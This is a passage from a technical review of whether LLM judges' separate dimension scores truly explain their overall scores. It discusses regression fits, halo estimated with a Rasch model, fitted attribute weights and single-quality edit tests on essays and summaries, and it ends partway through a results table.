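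Bhat and Varma, in *What makes the whole?*, found much higher values. They examined four models with three prompts on four datasets of summaries, dialogues and essays. Their question was whether LLM judges really build an overall score from the separate ratings or only produce output that looks as if they had. They used four tests:

1. Can a combination of the dimension scores reconstruct the overall score?
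2. Is the inferred combination stable, and does it match the way people combine the dimensions?
3. Do the dimension scores have real diagnostic value?
4. Do the scores respond when one quality of the text is deliberately damaged?

The judges' reconstruction $R^2$ ranged from 0.755 to 0.934, so even the lowest was above the 0.738 that Feuer and colleagues found for their best judge.

Bhat and Varma used Kendall's $\tau$ to compare each judge's order of importance for the dimensions with that of human raters, and found little agreement, with values from −0.07 to 0.20. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of dimension pairs that the two lists order the same way minus the share that they order differently. It is 1 for identical orders and 0 if agreements and disagreements balance. Five dimensions make ten pairs, so a $\tau$ of 0.20 would mean that the lists agreed on six pairs and disagreed on four.

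A judge's explanation can be faithful even if $\tau$ is low. For example, the judge might rely heavily on grammar where people rely on evidence, and report this correctly. But a user who assumes that the judge weights the dimensions as people do will misread its overall scores. The order of the dimensions is also unreliable if several have nearly equal weights, because small changes in the data can reverse it.

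The diagnostic test matters because dimension scores could reconstruct the overall score perfectly and still be useless to a student. If a judge gave an essay the same rating on every dimension, and did this for each essay, the ratings would predict the overall score but would not show an essay's strengths and weaknesses.

The damage test bears most directly on faithfulness. Bhat and Varma found that a judge's overall score can be easy to reconstruct from its dimension scores even when the judge is insensitive to damage aimed at a single quality. They therefore treat a high $R^2$ as weak evidence that a judge combines separate evaluations.

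They also found that the structure imposed by the rubric explained 38.4% of the variation in how the judges appeared to combine dimensions, while the choice of model explained only 2.2%. A high $R^2$ may therefore reflect the task that the researchers set more than the model that performed it.

### Why the two studies differ

One possible reason is that Feuer and colleagues' prompt told judges to consider how to weight the dimensions for each task before giving an overall verdict. A judge that follows this instruction will use different weights for different questions, but the regression fits one set of weights to all of them.

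Using one equation for all questions can lower $R^2$ considerably even if the judge follows its dimension scores exactly. Suppose half the questions are about coding and half ask for a story, and the judge bases its overall verdict only on correctness for coding and only on style for stories. If the correctness and style scores are independent and equally spread, the best single equation gives each a weight of 0.5, and $R^2$ is only 0.5. Schematic adherence uses a single equation, though Feuer and colleagues also define a version that fits separate weights to clusters of similar questions.

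Another possible reason is that Feuer and colleagues predicted comparisons between two answers, while Bhat and Varma predicted overall quality scores. $R^2$ depends on how much the ratings vary. Suppose a judge's overall score is a weighted sum of its dimension scores plus random error with a variance of 0.25. If the weighted sum has a variance of 1, $R^2$ is 1/1.25 = 0.8. If the texts are more alike and the sum has a variance of only 0.25, $R^2$ falls to 0.5, although the judge works in the same way. A collection that mixes excellent and terrible essays will thus tend to give a higher $R^2$ than a set of close comparisons.

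Failed replies may also have affected the results, because Feuer and colleagues recorded a tie whenever they could not extract a verdict from a judge's reply. This happened with about 8% to 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's dimension scores, depending on the set-up, compared with 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. These ties could raise or lower $R^2$. A reply that fails completely becomes a row of ties, which is easy to fit, but a reply that lacks only the overall verdict pairs real dimension scores with a meaningless tie. The published failure rates cover the five dimensions but not the overall verdict, so the size of the effect is unclear. Failed replies can hardly be the full explanation, because QwQ-32B failed on at most about 5% of dimension scores and still had an $R^2$ below 0.5.

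The studies' findings also differ on how much the model matters. Feuer and colleagues gave every judge the same rubric and found values from about 0.10 to 0.74, whereas Bhat and Varma attributed very little of the variation to the model. The studies used different outcome measures and models, so their results are not strictly contradictory. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), a follow-up, is closer to Bhat and Varma's view. It treats low schematic adherence as a bias to correct for, but attributes it more to weaknesses in benchmark design than to random failures by particular judges.

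The most informative experiment would give the same judges the same texts under both kinds of prompt. Until someone runs it, task-specific weighting seems a good explanation for part of the gap between the studies. It does not explain why GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B differ so much under the same instructions. A low $R^2$ is therefore a reason to investigate a judge, but it does not prove that the judge's explanations are false.

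### How a shared cause produces a high $R^2$

A high value is not conclusive either, because regression can make even scorer B, the impression-driven scorer from the previous section, look as if it combines its dimension scores.

To see this, let $h$ be the general impression, with a variance of 1. Each dimension score is $h$ plus a component of its own, such as the number of grammar errors for the grammar score. The overall score is $h$ plus a little random error:

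$$s_j = h + u_j, \qquad y = h + e$$

No dimension score appears in the formula for $y$. If all the added components are independent, with variance $v$ for each $u_j$ and $w$ for $e$, then regressing $y$ on the $k$ dimension scores gives

$$\beta_j = \frac{1}{k + v}, \qquad R^2 = \frac{1}{1 + w} \times \frac{1}{1 + v/k}$$

With three dimensions, $v = 0.3$ and $w = 0.1$, every fitted weight is 0.30 and $R^2$ is 0.83, in the middle of Bhat and Varma's range. The scorer appears to weight its three dimensions equally, even though forcing the grammar score up or down would not change the overall score.

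Adding dimensions to a rubric raises $R^2$ even when the dimension scores don't determine the overall score. With the same variances, $R^2$ is 0.70 for one dimension, 0.83 for three and 0.88 for ten, because averaging more dimension scores gives a better estimate of the impression behind them. So adding dimensions doesn't strengthen the evidence that the explanations are faithful.

Correlated dimension scores also make the individual weights uncertain. If grammar and organisation always receive the same score, an equation that gives them weights of 0.5 and 0.25 makes the same predictions as one that gives them 0.25 and 0.5. The data then provide no basis for choosing between the equations. Real dimension scores are rarely identical, but they can be strongly correlated. In one of Feuer and colleagues' set-ups, the rank correlations between most pairs of dimensions were above 0.93.

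Researchers can add other measured features, such as essay length, to the regression. If the fitted weight for grammar then falls sharply, length may explain part of grammar's apparent effect. However, this works only for causes that someone has thought of and measured. A general impression isn't measured directly, so researchers have to estimate it from the pattern of the ratings.

### Estimating halo from residual correlations

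Halo is the carry-over of a general impression into the separate ratings. Even a scorer with no halo should give correlated scores to a typical set of essays, since good writers tend to do well on several dimensions at once.

In the preprint *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tries to remove the genuine correlation first. Twelve LLM judges scored 977 Portuguese essays written as practice for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each judge scored every essay three times, rating all five dimensions in one response, from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. The overall score is the sum of the five ratings.

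The study uses a many-facet Rasch model, a standard method in educational testing for separating the quality of an essay from the strictness of its rater. For essay $i$, judge $g$, dimension $j$ and repetition $r$, the model is

$$\log \frac{P_m}{P_{m-1}} = \theta_i - \alpha_g - \delta_j - \rho_r - \tau_m$$

Here $P_m$ is the probability of a rating at level $m$ of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the quality of the essay, $\alpha_g$ is the judge's severity and $\delta_j$ is the difficulty of the dimension. The other two terms allow for differences between repetitions and between levels of the scale. The model gives an expected score for every rating. The residual is the actual score minus the expected score, divided by the expected spread of the score. Sunkavalli calculates the correlation between the residuals for each pair of dimensions and averages the correlations over all ten pairs.

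Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give each of two essays 120 for grammar and 120 for argument. The judge instead gives the first essay 160 for both and the second 80 for both. The grammar and argument residuals rise and fall together, which is the pattern a halo effect would produce. If the two sets of residuals were unrelated, their correlation would be near zero.

Residual correlations across the twelve judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, with a mean of 0.264. The raw correlations were much higher, from 0.48 to 0.79, so under the model, much of the overlap comes from the essays themselves.

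Whether 0.264 is high depends on the comparison. Sunkavalli first compared it with trained human raters on two sets of English essays, who had values of 0.00 to 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other. This suggested that the judges had at least as much halo as people. But the comparison mixed different essays, languages and rubrics, and the preprint treats it as superseded by a later check in which the judges rated the same English essays as the people, on the same dimensions:

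| Essays | LLM judges, range | LLM judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No LLM judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. The study therefore found no credible evidence that LLM judges show more halo than trained people. Sunkavalli doesn't claim they show less, and considers the question unresolved until someone repeats the matched comparison with a preregistered plan.

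The human figures also show a weakness in the method. The human raters' residual correlations were 0.00 to 0.26 when the model included only people, but 0.36 to 0.59 for the same raters and essays when it also included the LLM judges. A likely reason is that the eleven judges outnumbered the two people and largely determined the estimate of each essay's quality. A person who sincerely thought an essay was better than the judges did would then have positive residuals on every dimension, which the method would count as halo. Residual correlations therefore partly measure disagreement with the other raters, and values from different studies are not comparable.

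Sunkavalli also tested a remedy by having six of the cheaper judges rate 125 of the ENEM essays again, with a separate call for each dimension so that no judge could see its other ratings. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges. The test was exploratory, but it suggests that about half of the halo comes from rating all the dimensions together. The other half cannot come from copying earlier ratings. It may reflect an impression that the model forms again each time it reads the essay, or real qualities that the Rasch model fails to remove. Steering experiments, covered in a later section, test more directly for shared control inside the model.

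Scoring each dimension in a separate call changes more than the halo effect. When Feuer and colleagues had dimensions judged one at a time, the scores changed greatly but the ranking of the chatbots stayed largely the same. Asking for one overall score instead of five dimension scores also shifts the results. In Sunkavalli's data, it moved a judge's average score for the same essays by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the judge. A sum of dimension scores and a directly requested overall score are therefore different measurements, even from the same model. Regression would not reveal a uniform shift between them, because the constant $\beta_0$ absorbs it.

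### Fitted weights from 21 judges

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far of whether dimension scores collected in separate calls, which may reduce halo, still predict the overall verdict. In the study, 21 LLM judges chose the better response in each of 50,013 pairs from 17 public data sources. In separate calls, they decided which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or level of detail. They made every attribute comparison in both orders of presentation, which took 182.7 million calls.

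Cao and colleagues distinguish between perception, which is how a judge compares the responses on each attribute, and prioritisation, which is how much each attribute counts towards its choice. Two judges that choose different responses might differ in either.

Judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, slightly below the 91.9% for judges that chose the same winner. In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which of two responses about home workouts was better. All 19 found the same response more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent answers about insight found the other response more insightful.

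The 85.9% figure covers 19 judges, because Cao and colleagues excluded two that strongly favoured responses in a particular position. With all 21, the figure is 83.6%. The 85.9% figure also counts a comparison only if both judges gave the same definite answer in both orders, which leaves out many unclear cases. For judges that chose different winners, agreement was much lower on some very important attributes, at 64.2% on factual accuracy and 66.0% on the correctness of the final answer, compared with 91.5% on harmfulness.

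To estimate prioritisation, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which predicts a choice between two options instead of a score:

$$\Pr(y = A) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{j=1}^{87} w_j d_j\Big)$$

Here $d_j$ is the judge's comparison of the two responses on attribute $j$, $w_j$ is the fitted weight, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability.

The weights were highly reproducible. When the researchers split each judge's data in half and fitted the weights to each half separately, the reliability was between 0.911 and 0.986. The weights differed clearly between judges, with an average correlation of 0.609. Gemma-4-31B, for example, gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The fitted weights are evidently a stable description of each judge's choices, and they would help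 a developer understand why two judges disagree.

Cao and colleagues state that the weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation. The weights are therefore not evidence that the judge calculates its choice from the weighted attributes.

First, the judge made its overall choice and its attribute comparisons in separate calls. The prompt for the choice did not include the written comparisons, so they could not have influenced it. The equation still predicted about 82% of choices correctly. The judge may well consider similar qualities when it chooses, but the link between the recorded choices and comparisons must come from something they share, such as the responses being judged or the model's general view of those responses.

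Second, the researchers repeated the fit using one common set of attribute comparisons for all the judges instead of each judge's own. The fitted weights still differed between judges, but accuracy hardly changed (0.820 versus 0.822), so predicting a judge's choices well does not show that the judge used its own comparisons.

The linear equation also doesn't capture everything behind a judge's choice. Cao and colleagues selected cases in which two judges had definite, consistent answers on at least 20 shared attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases. They may have had different priorities, the matched comparisons may have omitted a relevant quality, or the size of a difference may have mattered. The comparisons record which response is clearer, for example, but not by how much.

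### Setting the weights directly

Fitted weights have a practical use regardless of what happens inside the model. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons fixed and fitted new weights to the preferred answers in each dataset, a procedure they call reweighting. Average agreement with those answers on data held back for testing rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Much of the gain came from one dataset with unusually clear style differences, and without it the average improvement was 3.99 percentage points.

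Cao and colleagues compared reweighting with fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, on four judges. Reweighting was more accurate on all four when trained on 256 labelled examples from each source, but fine-tuning was better on three with the full training data, perhaps because it can also change how the model assesses the attributes.

They then tried to change the judges' priorities with a rubric. For each judge and data source, they listed the six attributes with the largest weights as criteria in the prompt, then compared the result with reweighting based on the same six attributes. Reweighting was more accurate for three judges and only 0.07 points less accurate for the fourth.

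On Qwen3.5-4B, the rubric improved accuracy, but the judge's fitted weights moved further from the target. For all four judges, the original attribute comparisons became worse at predicting the new choices. Cao and colleagues conclude that naming criteria in a rubric does not directly set their weights, because the judge still determines how much each one counts and how conflicts between them are resolved. The rubric may also have changed how the judges interpreted the attributes, in which case the original comparisons would be out of date. Either way, a developer who adds "accuracy" to a rubric can't assume that accuracy now has the intended influence. A later section covers asking the model what weights it used.

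Reweighting avoids this uncertainty by using a formula, rather than the judge model, to make the final choice. The formula's weights are known, so anyone can calculate how much each attribute contributed to that choice. However, the weights do not explain the choice the judge would have made by itself.

### Dropping a dimension from a formula

When researchers calculate the overall score themselves, they can easily remove a dimension and calculate it again. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, did this for a measure of how well language models reason. GPT-4o-mini rated written solutions to test questions from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. In their rubric, "faithfulness" means internal consistency and not the property that this report examines. The judge gave no overall score. The researchers rescaled each rating to run from 0 to 1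 and took the average:

$$\text{reasoning score} = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{d=1}^{4} \frac{s_d - 1}{4}$$

Their final measure averages this score over the 10% of solutions in which a model was most confident. To test whether the measure depended on any one dimension, they left out each dimension in turn and recalculated two results, the gap ratio and transfer. The gap ratio is the average difference in reasoning scores between models whose accuracy is within 3 percentage points of each other, divided by the average difference in their accuracy. Transfer is the average rank correlation between the models' scores on five benchmarks and their scores on a sixth.

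| Dimensions in the formula | Gap ratio | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 7.4 | 0.71 |
| Without faithfulness | 7.5 | 0.71 |
| Without coherence | 6.6 | 0.62 |
| Without utility | 6.5 | 0.63 |
| Without factuality | 9.5 | 0.75 |

Removing faithfulness changed almost nothing. This makes sense because faithfulness, coherence and utility had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with one another, so coherence and utility still carried nearly the same information. Removing factuality, which had correlations of only 0.35 to 0.61 with the others, had the largest effect on the gap ratio.

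These results answer Pathak and colleagues' question of whether their measure is robust. They do not show how GPT-4o-mini works, because the judge's ratings stayed the same throughout. For instance, one repetitive but correct solution received 5 for factuality and 2 for everything else. Its overall score is 0.44 with the full formula, 0.25 without factuality, and 0.50 without faithfulness. Anyone could calculate these changes from the formula and the four ratings without running the judge again.

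The recalculation also cannot show why three of the dimensions were so closely correlated. Flawed reasoning may make a solution worse on all three, or the judge may have based all three ratings on one overall assessment. The judge also saw the correct answer to each question, so a wrong final answer could have lowered several ratings at once. Testing whether factuality affects the other ratings would require removing that dimension from the prompt and having GPT-4o-mini rate the same solutions again.

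## Changing one quality of the text

Past ratings cannot show how a scorer would react if one quality of a text changed. Many tests that edit the text only check whether the score falls when the text gets worse. A test of dimension-level explanations also has to record the scores that should stay the same.

### Making a single-dimension edit

The tester picks a quality the rubric names, such as subject-verb agreement under grammar, and writes down in advance which scores should change. *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for testing LLM judges, requires each edit to come with a statement of where it applies, how the verdict should change and what checks the edited text must pass. Without such a statement, a tester can find a reason afterwards for almost any pattern of scores.

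The edit can come from a simple rule, which is easy to repeat, or from a language model, which usually produces more natural text.

The next step is to check that the other qualities stayed the same. The edits in *From Structure to Validity* (2026) include deleting required information, altering a fact and leaving out a safety warning. The researchers revised any edit that failed this check and discarded it if they still couldn't isolate the change. From 1,500 cases, they kept 1,498 edits aimed at one criterion and 1,409 aimed at several criteria from different dimensions.

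Testers should not use the scorer under test to check whether an edit changed only one quality. If they do, they will discard exactly the cases in which changing one quality moved the other scores.

Finally, the tester scores both versions with the same prompt and compares the change in the target dimension's score with the noise floor and with the changes in the other dimensions and the overall score.

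### Eight edits to student essays

An early study of this kind, by Wang and colleagues, tested only the overall score. They read the rubrics of four English tests (IELTS, TOEFL, TOEIC and PTE Academic) and of ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. All five rubrics emphasised conventions and accuracy, language complexity, and organisation and development. The researchers left out relevance to the topic because they saw no way to change an essay's content without also changing its language.

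They compared three small language models (BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa) with four LLMs (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and two Llama 3 models) as scorers. They fine-tuned the small models on 9,900 graded TOEFL essays and gave the LLMs the rubric in a prompt. The table gives average changes in the overall score, which ranges from 1 to 5, for 1,100 other TOEFL essays. The LLM prompts for these results included no graded examples.

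| Concept group | Edit | BERT | DeBERTa | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventions | Correct all errors | +1.03 | +0.99 | +0.92 | +0.64 |
| | Misspell words | −0.92 | −0.92 | −0.80 | −0.56 |
| | Add agreement errors | −0.22 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| | Swap word order | −1.26 | −1.24 | −0.80 | −0.41 |
| Complexity | Make language more complex | +0.42 | +0.33 | +0.66 | +1.19 |
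| | Simplify language | −0.69 | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Organisation | Shuffle sentences within paragraphs | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
| | Shuffle sentences across the essay | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.29 | −0.19 |

Shuffling a whole essay lowered the score GPT-4 gave it by 0.29 points and barely changed the score BERT gave it. Yet BERT agreed far better with human graders, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.736 against 0.380 for GPT-4. This measure of agreement is 1 for identical ratings and penalises large disagreements most. A scorer can therefore agree closely with human graders without using everything in the rubric. This is probably because students who organise an essay well usually also spell well and have a wide vocabulary, so a scorer can get the grade roughly right from the language alone.

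The LLMs also had gaps in their sensitivity to the edits. Simplifying the language barely changed GPT-3.5's scores (+0.01). The table doesn't show whether GPT-4 reacted strongly enough to shuffling, because Wang and colleagues did not ask people to grade the edited essays. However, a model's agreement can improve without making it less sensitive to the rubric. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 100 essays raised its kappa from 0.408 to 0.592, and the researchers report that it still responded to the edits.

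Their purity checks show that simplification also shortened the essays by about one standard deviation (1.06), so some of BERT's 0.69-point drop may be due to the shorter length. Error correction appeared to make the vocabulary less rare, by 1.51 standard deviations, but this is probably a fault in the measure, which relies on word frequencies and would count a misspelled word as rare.

### Whether the feedback reflected the edit

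Wang and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4's written feedback changed when an essay was edited. After GPT-4 scored an ELLIPSE essay, they prompted it again for comments on organisation, language use and conventions. Three linguistics students then compared the feedback on the original with the feedback on the edited version, without seeing either essay. For a spelling edit, they had to say which feedback pointed out spelling errors more clearly or more often. There were 200 pairs, 25 for each type of edit.

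By majority vote, the students identified the right feedback in all 25 pairs for more complex language, and in 80% of pairs for swapped words, 72% for corrected errors and 68% for misspellings. The rate was 48% for agreement errors, 40% for shuffling within paragraphs and 32% for simplification. It was only 20% (five pairs) for shuffling across the essay, where they chose the wrong feedback in two other pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original essays were already simple and poorly organised, so GPT-4 made similar complaints about both versions. Complaints that apply to every essay in the set do little to explain why a particular essay got a low score.

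The one pair they print in full shows a different problem. The edit only added misspellings, and the new feedback lists dozens of them. But the feedback on the original said the essay "begins with a clear topic sentence", while the feedback on the misspelled version said the introduction lacked a clear thesis. So feedback can pass the students' test and still contain a new complaint about a quality that nobody edited, though one example can't show how often this happens.

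### Which other dimensions move

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, measured this effect in dimension scores. They took 1,000 short texts, mostly summaries and paraphrases, and made 18 edited versions of each. GPT-4 wrote 14 types of edit from handwritten examples, and simple rules produced the other four. The judges rated every version from 1 to 5 on ten dimensions and on overall quality, with a separate prompt for each rating.

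The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average ratings fell after five of the edits, with the target dimension in bold.

| Edit | Grammaticality | Coherence | Simplicity | Non-contradiction | Non-hallucination | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | **3.65** | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 1.70 |
| Conflicting facts | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.54 | **3.68** | 3.41 | 3.09 |
| Unsupported details | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.10 | 1.18 | **2.17** | 0.39 |
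| Unsupported continuation | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.23 | **1.01** | 0.04 |
| Reordered sentences | 0.17 | **0.15** | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Conflicting facts had the widest effect. In one example, a man in a chat recommends other tablet brands over Apple, but in the edited summary he calls Apple the best brand. The edited sentence is grammatical, and under the prompt's definition of grammaticality, the judge was supposed to disregard content and meaning. This type of edit still lowered the grammaticality score by 2.78 points.

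Selectivity is the drop in the scores an edit should lower minus the drop in the scores it should leave unchanged. Conflicting facts should not have affected the five dimensions that concern only the writing (grammaticality, fluency, coherence, simplicity and readability), but those scores fell by 2.80 on average, so selectivity was 3.68 − 2.80 = 0.88. For spelling mistakes, the seven dimensions that should have stayed the same fell by 0.89, so selectivity was 3.65 − 0.89 = 2.76. GPT-3.5 could therefore separate grammar from other qualities fairly well but could barely separate a factual conflict from bad writing.

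Because each rating came from a separate prompt, the judge must have reacted to the contradiction separately each time. It also kept reacting to grammar and contradictions when Hu and colleagues gave it an empty criterion, which suggests that it does so by default and not because it misreads particular definitions. Telling the judge to consider only the stated criterion gave small and unstable improvements.

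GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should fall, but worse at keeping the others unchanged. Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for evaluation, hardly distinguished between the dimensions. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) calls this kind of confusion a failure of discriminant validity, meaning that measures of different things give results that are too similar.

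### Newer scorers

These models are all several generations old. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence. It uses 105 questions from HealthBench, the medical test with yes-or-no criteria written by physicians. GPT-5.6-Terra answered each question, then made the smallest edit that would turn one criterion from a pass to a fail, or the reverse, without seeing the other criteria. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged every version three times, and the majority verdict counted.

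When an edit made an answer fail a criterion it had passed, the answer also newly failed at least one other criterion in the same physician-written rubric in 53% of cases. When an edit made an answer pass a criterion it had failed, the answer also newly passed at least one other criterion in 29% of cases.

Skalnes and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the rubric. For example, one criterion might ask for a dose and another for a dose suited to the patient's weight, so deleting a single sentence would fail both. Redundancy is surely part of the explanation, but the same counts could come from an editor that deleted too much or a judge that marked down a worse answer on every criterion. Chance could also contribute: if nine other criteria each had a 3% chance of switching at random, 24% of edits would appear to affect at least one of them.

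The study also suggests that making an answer worse on one criterion affects other criteria more often than making it better does. Skalnes and colleagues made the same edits for criteria written by language models and checked the edited answers against the physicians' rubric. Making an answer fail one of the model-written criteria changed the result on at least one of the physicians' criteria in 43–53% of cases, compared with 13–18% when the edit made it pass. A tester who only makes texts worse may therefore overestimate how much improving one quality would raise the other scores.

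Some recent tests edit a quality that the scorer should ignore. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) reports such a test of an LLM-based system that scores written responses for competencies such as collaboration, where writing skill should not count. Spelling errors and reading level barely changed the system's scores. Small models can still fail to respond to qualities that should count. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B changed its verdict in the intended direction for only 37.7% of 493 pairs of responses, where one response was written to satisfy the rubric and the other to violate it.

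### What each pattern means for the explanation

If a tester scrambles an essay and its organisation score stays at 4, the score is not measuring organisation, or at least not the part that the edit damaged. A comment based on that score gives the student no information about how well the essay is organised. GPT-3.5's coherence ratings were nearly as insensitive. Reordering the sentences lowered them by 0.15, slightly less than it lowered the grammaticality ratings, although human raters agreed that coherence had suffered.

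A score can also stay nearly the same because the edit was too weak. Hu and colleagues added repetition to damage fluency, and GPT-3.5's fluency ratings fell by only 0.20. But the human raters also tended to overlook the repetition, even though the definition mentioned it. Before blaming the scorer, a tester should check that people notice the damage.

If every dimension score changes, as with conflicting facts, the scorer is responding to the flaw, but its dimension scores do not show what the flaw is. The overall score may be right to fall, but the explanation is still unfaithful, because someone who reads the low grammar score as a reason for the low overall score will correct grammar that was not at fault. This pattern also produces high $R^2$ values, and it fits the result of Bhat and Varma's damage test, described in the previous section.

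In the remaining case, the target dimension's score changes but the overall score does not, as with scorer B in the earlier example. The dimension score still gives the student a useful diagnosis, but it does not explain the overall score. GPT-3.5's scores followed this pattern for unsupported continuations. Non-hallucination fell by 1.01 and the overall score by 0.04, although the definition of overall quality included whether the source supported all the information in the text.

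How small a change in the overall score counts as no change depends on the weights. A plain average of GPT-3.5's ten dimension scores would have fallen by only 0.18 after this edit, so nobody should expect a drop of a whole point. The same comparison can be made for other edits:

| Edit | Fall in the average of ten dimensions | Fall in the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 1.62 | 1.70 |
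| Conflicting facts | 3.03 | 3.09 |
| Unsupported details | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Unsupported continuation | 0.18 | 0.04 |

GPT-3.5's overall score followed the average for spelling and factual conflicts, but invented material had at most half of an equal weight in that score. GPT-4's overall score, by contrast, fell by 0.82 after unsupported continuations. The same comment about invented material could therefore be faithful for GPT-4 and nearly false for GPT-3.5.

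### When spillover is correct

One objection to these tests is that qualities are linked in real writing, so a scorer is sometimes right to change several dimension scores at once. For example, Hu and colleagues define fluency to include grammar, so the 3.27-point fall in fluency after spelling mistakes follows from their rubric. Bad spelling can also make an argument harder to follow, and an essay with a third of its words out of order may no longer present its evidence clearly.

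Human grades also seem to support the objection. In Sunkavalli's data, the raw correlation between dimensions was 0.64 for human grades of the Brazilian essays and 0.54 to 0.74 for human raters of the English ones. The LLM judges' raw correlations were similar, and Sunkavalli attributes such correlations mainly to real links between writers' abilities.

However, a link between two abilities does not justify changing the score for one quality of a text when only the other was edited. Good spellers may tend to organise their essays well, but correcting an essay's spelling does not change its organisation. A scorer that raises the organisation score after such a correction is using spelling as a proxy for organisation. The proxy may be accurate for most students, but it is unfair to a dyslexic student who has planned an essay carefully.

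Human ratings of the edited texts can separate correct spillover from the rest. For each dimension $i$ that the tester did not target, the excess is

$$\text{excess}_i = \Delta s_i^{\text{scorer}} - \Delta s_i^{\text{human}}$$

Suppose a tester adds grammar errors to an essay. Human raters lower the grammar score by 2 points and organisation by 0.5, and leave evidence unchanged, while the scorer lowers the three by 2, 1.5 and 1. Half a point of the fall in organisation is justified because people also found the essay harder to follow. The remaining point is excess, and so is the whole fall in evidence. The same ratings would also show whether the edit had damaged other qualities, because people would mark those down. This is a fuller check than the one by Huang and colleagues, whose graders only had to name the damaged quality.

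Hu and colleagues ran a simpler version of the comparison. Forty annotators saw the original and edited texts side by side and said whether the edited one was better, worse or equal on a given dimension. When they were given detailed definitions, their most common answer matched the researchers' expectations for 94.4% of the combinations of edit and dimension. This agreement makes a 2.78-point drop in grammaticality for a factual conflict very hard to defend. But the annotators judged only four source texts and gave the direction of each change, not its size, so their answers can't be used as the human term in the formula.

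The rating method also affects the result. Raters who compare two versions side by side can see the edit and reason about what the definition implies, while raters who grade a single version will react more as teachers do, including by showing a halo effect. The side-by-side method, with a rating scale added, is therefore better for testing whether a scorer follows its rubric. For a comparison with ordinary grading, each rater should see one version and score one dimension, so that one rating is less likely to influence the next.

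A tester who already has trustworthy human scores can check statistically for dependence between dimensions without editing any texts. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) proposes a check called CorrGap and tests it on two sets of simulated ratings. CorrGap distinguished the set with random errors from the set in which a text's score on the target dimension went up by a point if the text did better on other dimensions and down by a point otherwise.

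Rating edited texts by hand is affordable for a single dimension. If individual raters differ from an essay's average rating by about 0.7 points, and a different person grades each version, the average change over 100 essays has a standard error of about 0.1 points. That is precise enough to detect an excess of half a point, but detecting an excess of 0.1 would take several thousand ratings.

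## Changing the rubric

A scorer can react to a flaw in a text even if the rubric doesn't mention it. Hu and colleagues' judges, for example, still marked down bad grammar when they had no criterion. A tester can find out whether the rubric's wording affects the score by editing the rubric and keeping the text fixed.

If a score depends on a criterion, reversing or replacing the criterion should change the score, but rewording it should not. Suppose a rubric rewards short answers and a judge gives a one-sentence answer full marks. If the tester changes the rubric to reward detailed answers, the score should fall. If the tester replaces "short" with "brief", the score should stay the same. Testers need both checks, because a judge that ignores the rubric would pass the rewording check. The tests apply mainly to LLM judges, which take the rubric as input.

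### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* starts with a test that involves no edits. Four language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answered the medical questions in HealthBench, and Qwen2.5-7B judged whether each answer met each criterion. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict these verdicts from the text of the criterion alone.

The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model wrote the answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on met and unmet criteria, so always guessing the same verdict gives 0.5. Plain accuracy would be misleading because always guessing the more common verdict is right 78% to 89% of the time on the main HealthBench set. A smaller test on research questions outside medicine gave a similar pattern.

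The researchers argue that a correct verdict should not be recoverable from the rubric alone, but even a perfect judge's verdicts would be predictable if some criteria are harder to meet than others. If 90% of answers meet each criterion in one half of the rubric and 10% meet each criterion in the other half, someone who reads only the criteria can predict 90% of a perfect judge's verdicts. The criteria that Qwen judged unmet were longer on average, which fits this explanation because a longer criterion usually contains more requirements.

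Training the same classifier on physicians' verdicts would help to settle the question. If the rubric text predicted those verdicts equally well, the signal would probably reflect difficulty rather than a fault in the judge. The study doesn't include this comparison, but the researchers ran two paired experiments to address the problem.

### Reversing the response or the criterion

In one experiment, they kept the conversation and the criterion fixed and reversed the response. Mistral-7B wrote one response to satisfy the criterion and another to violate it, and Qwen judged each separately. The previous section gave only the first row of the results:

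| Qwen's verdicts | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reversal | 186 | 37.7% |
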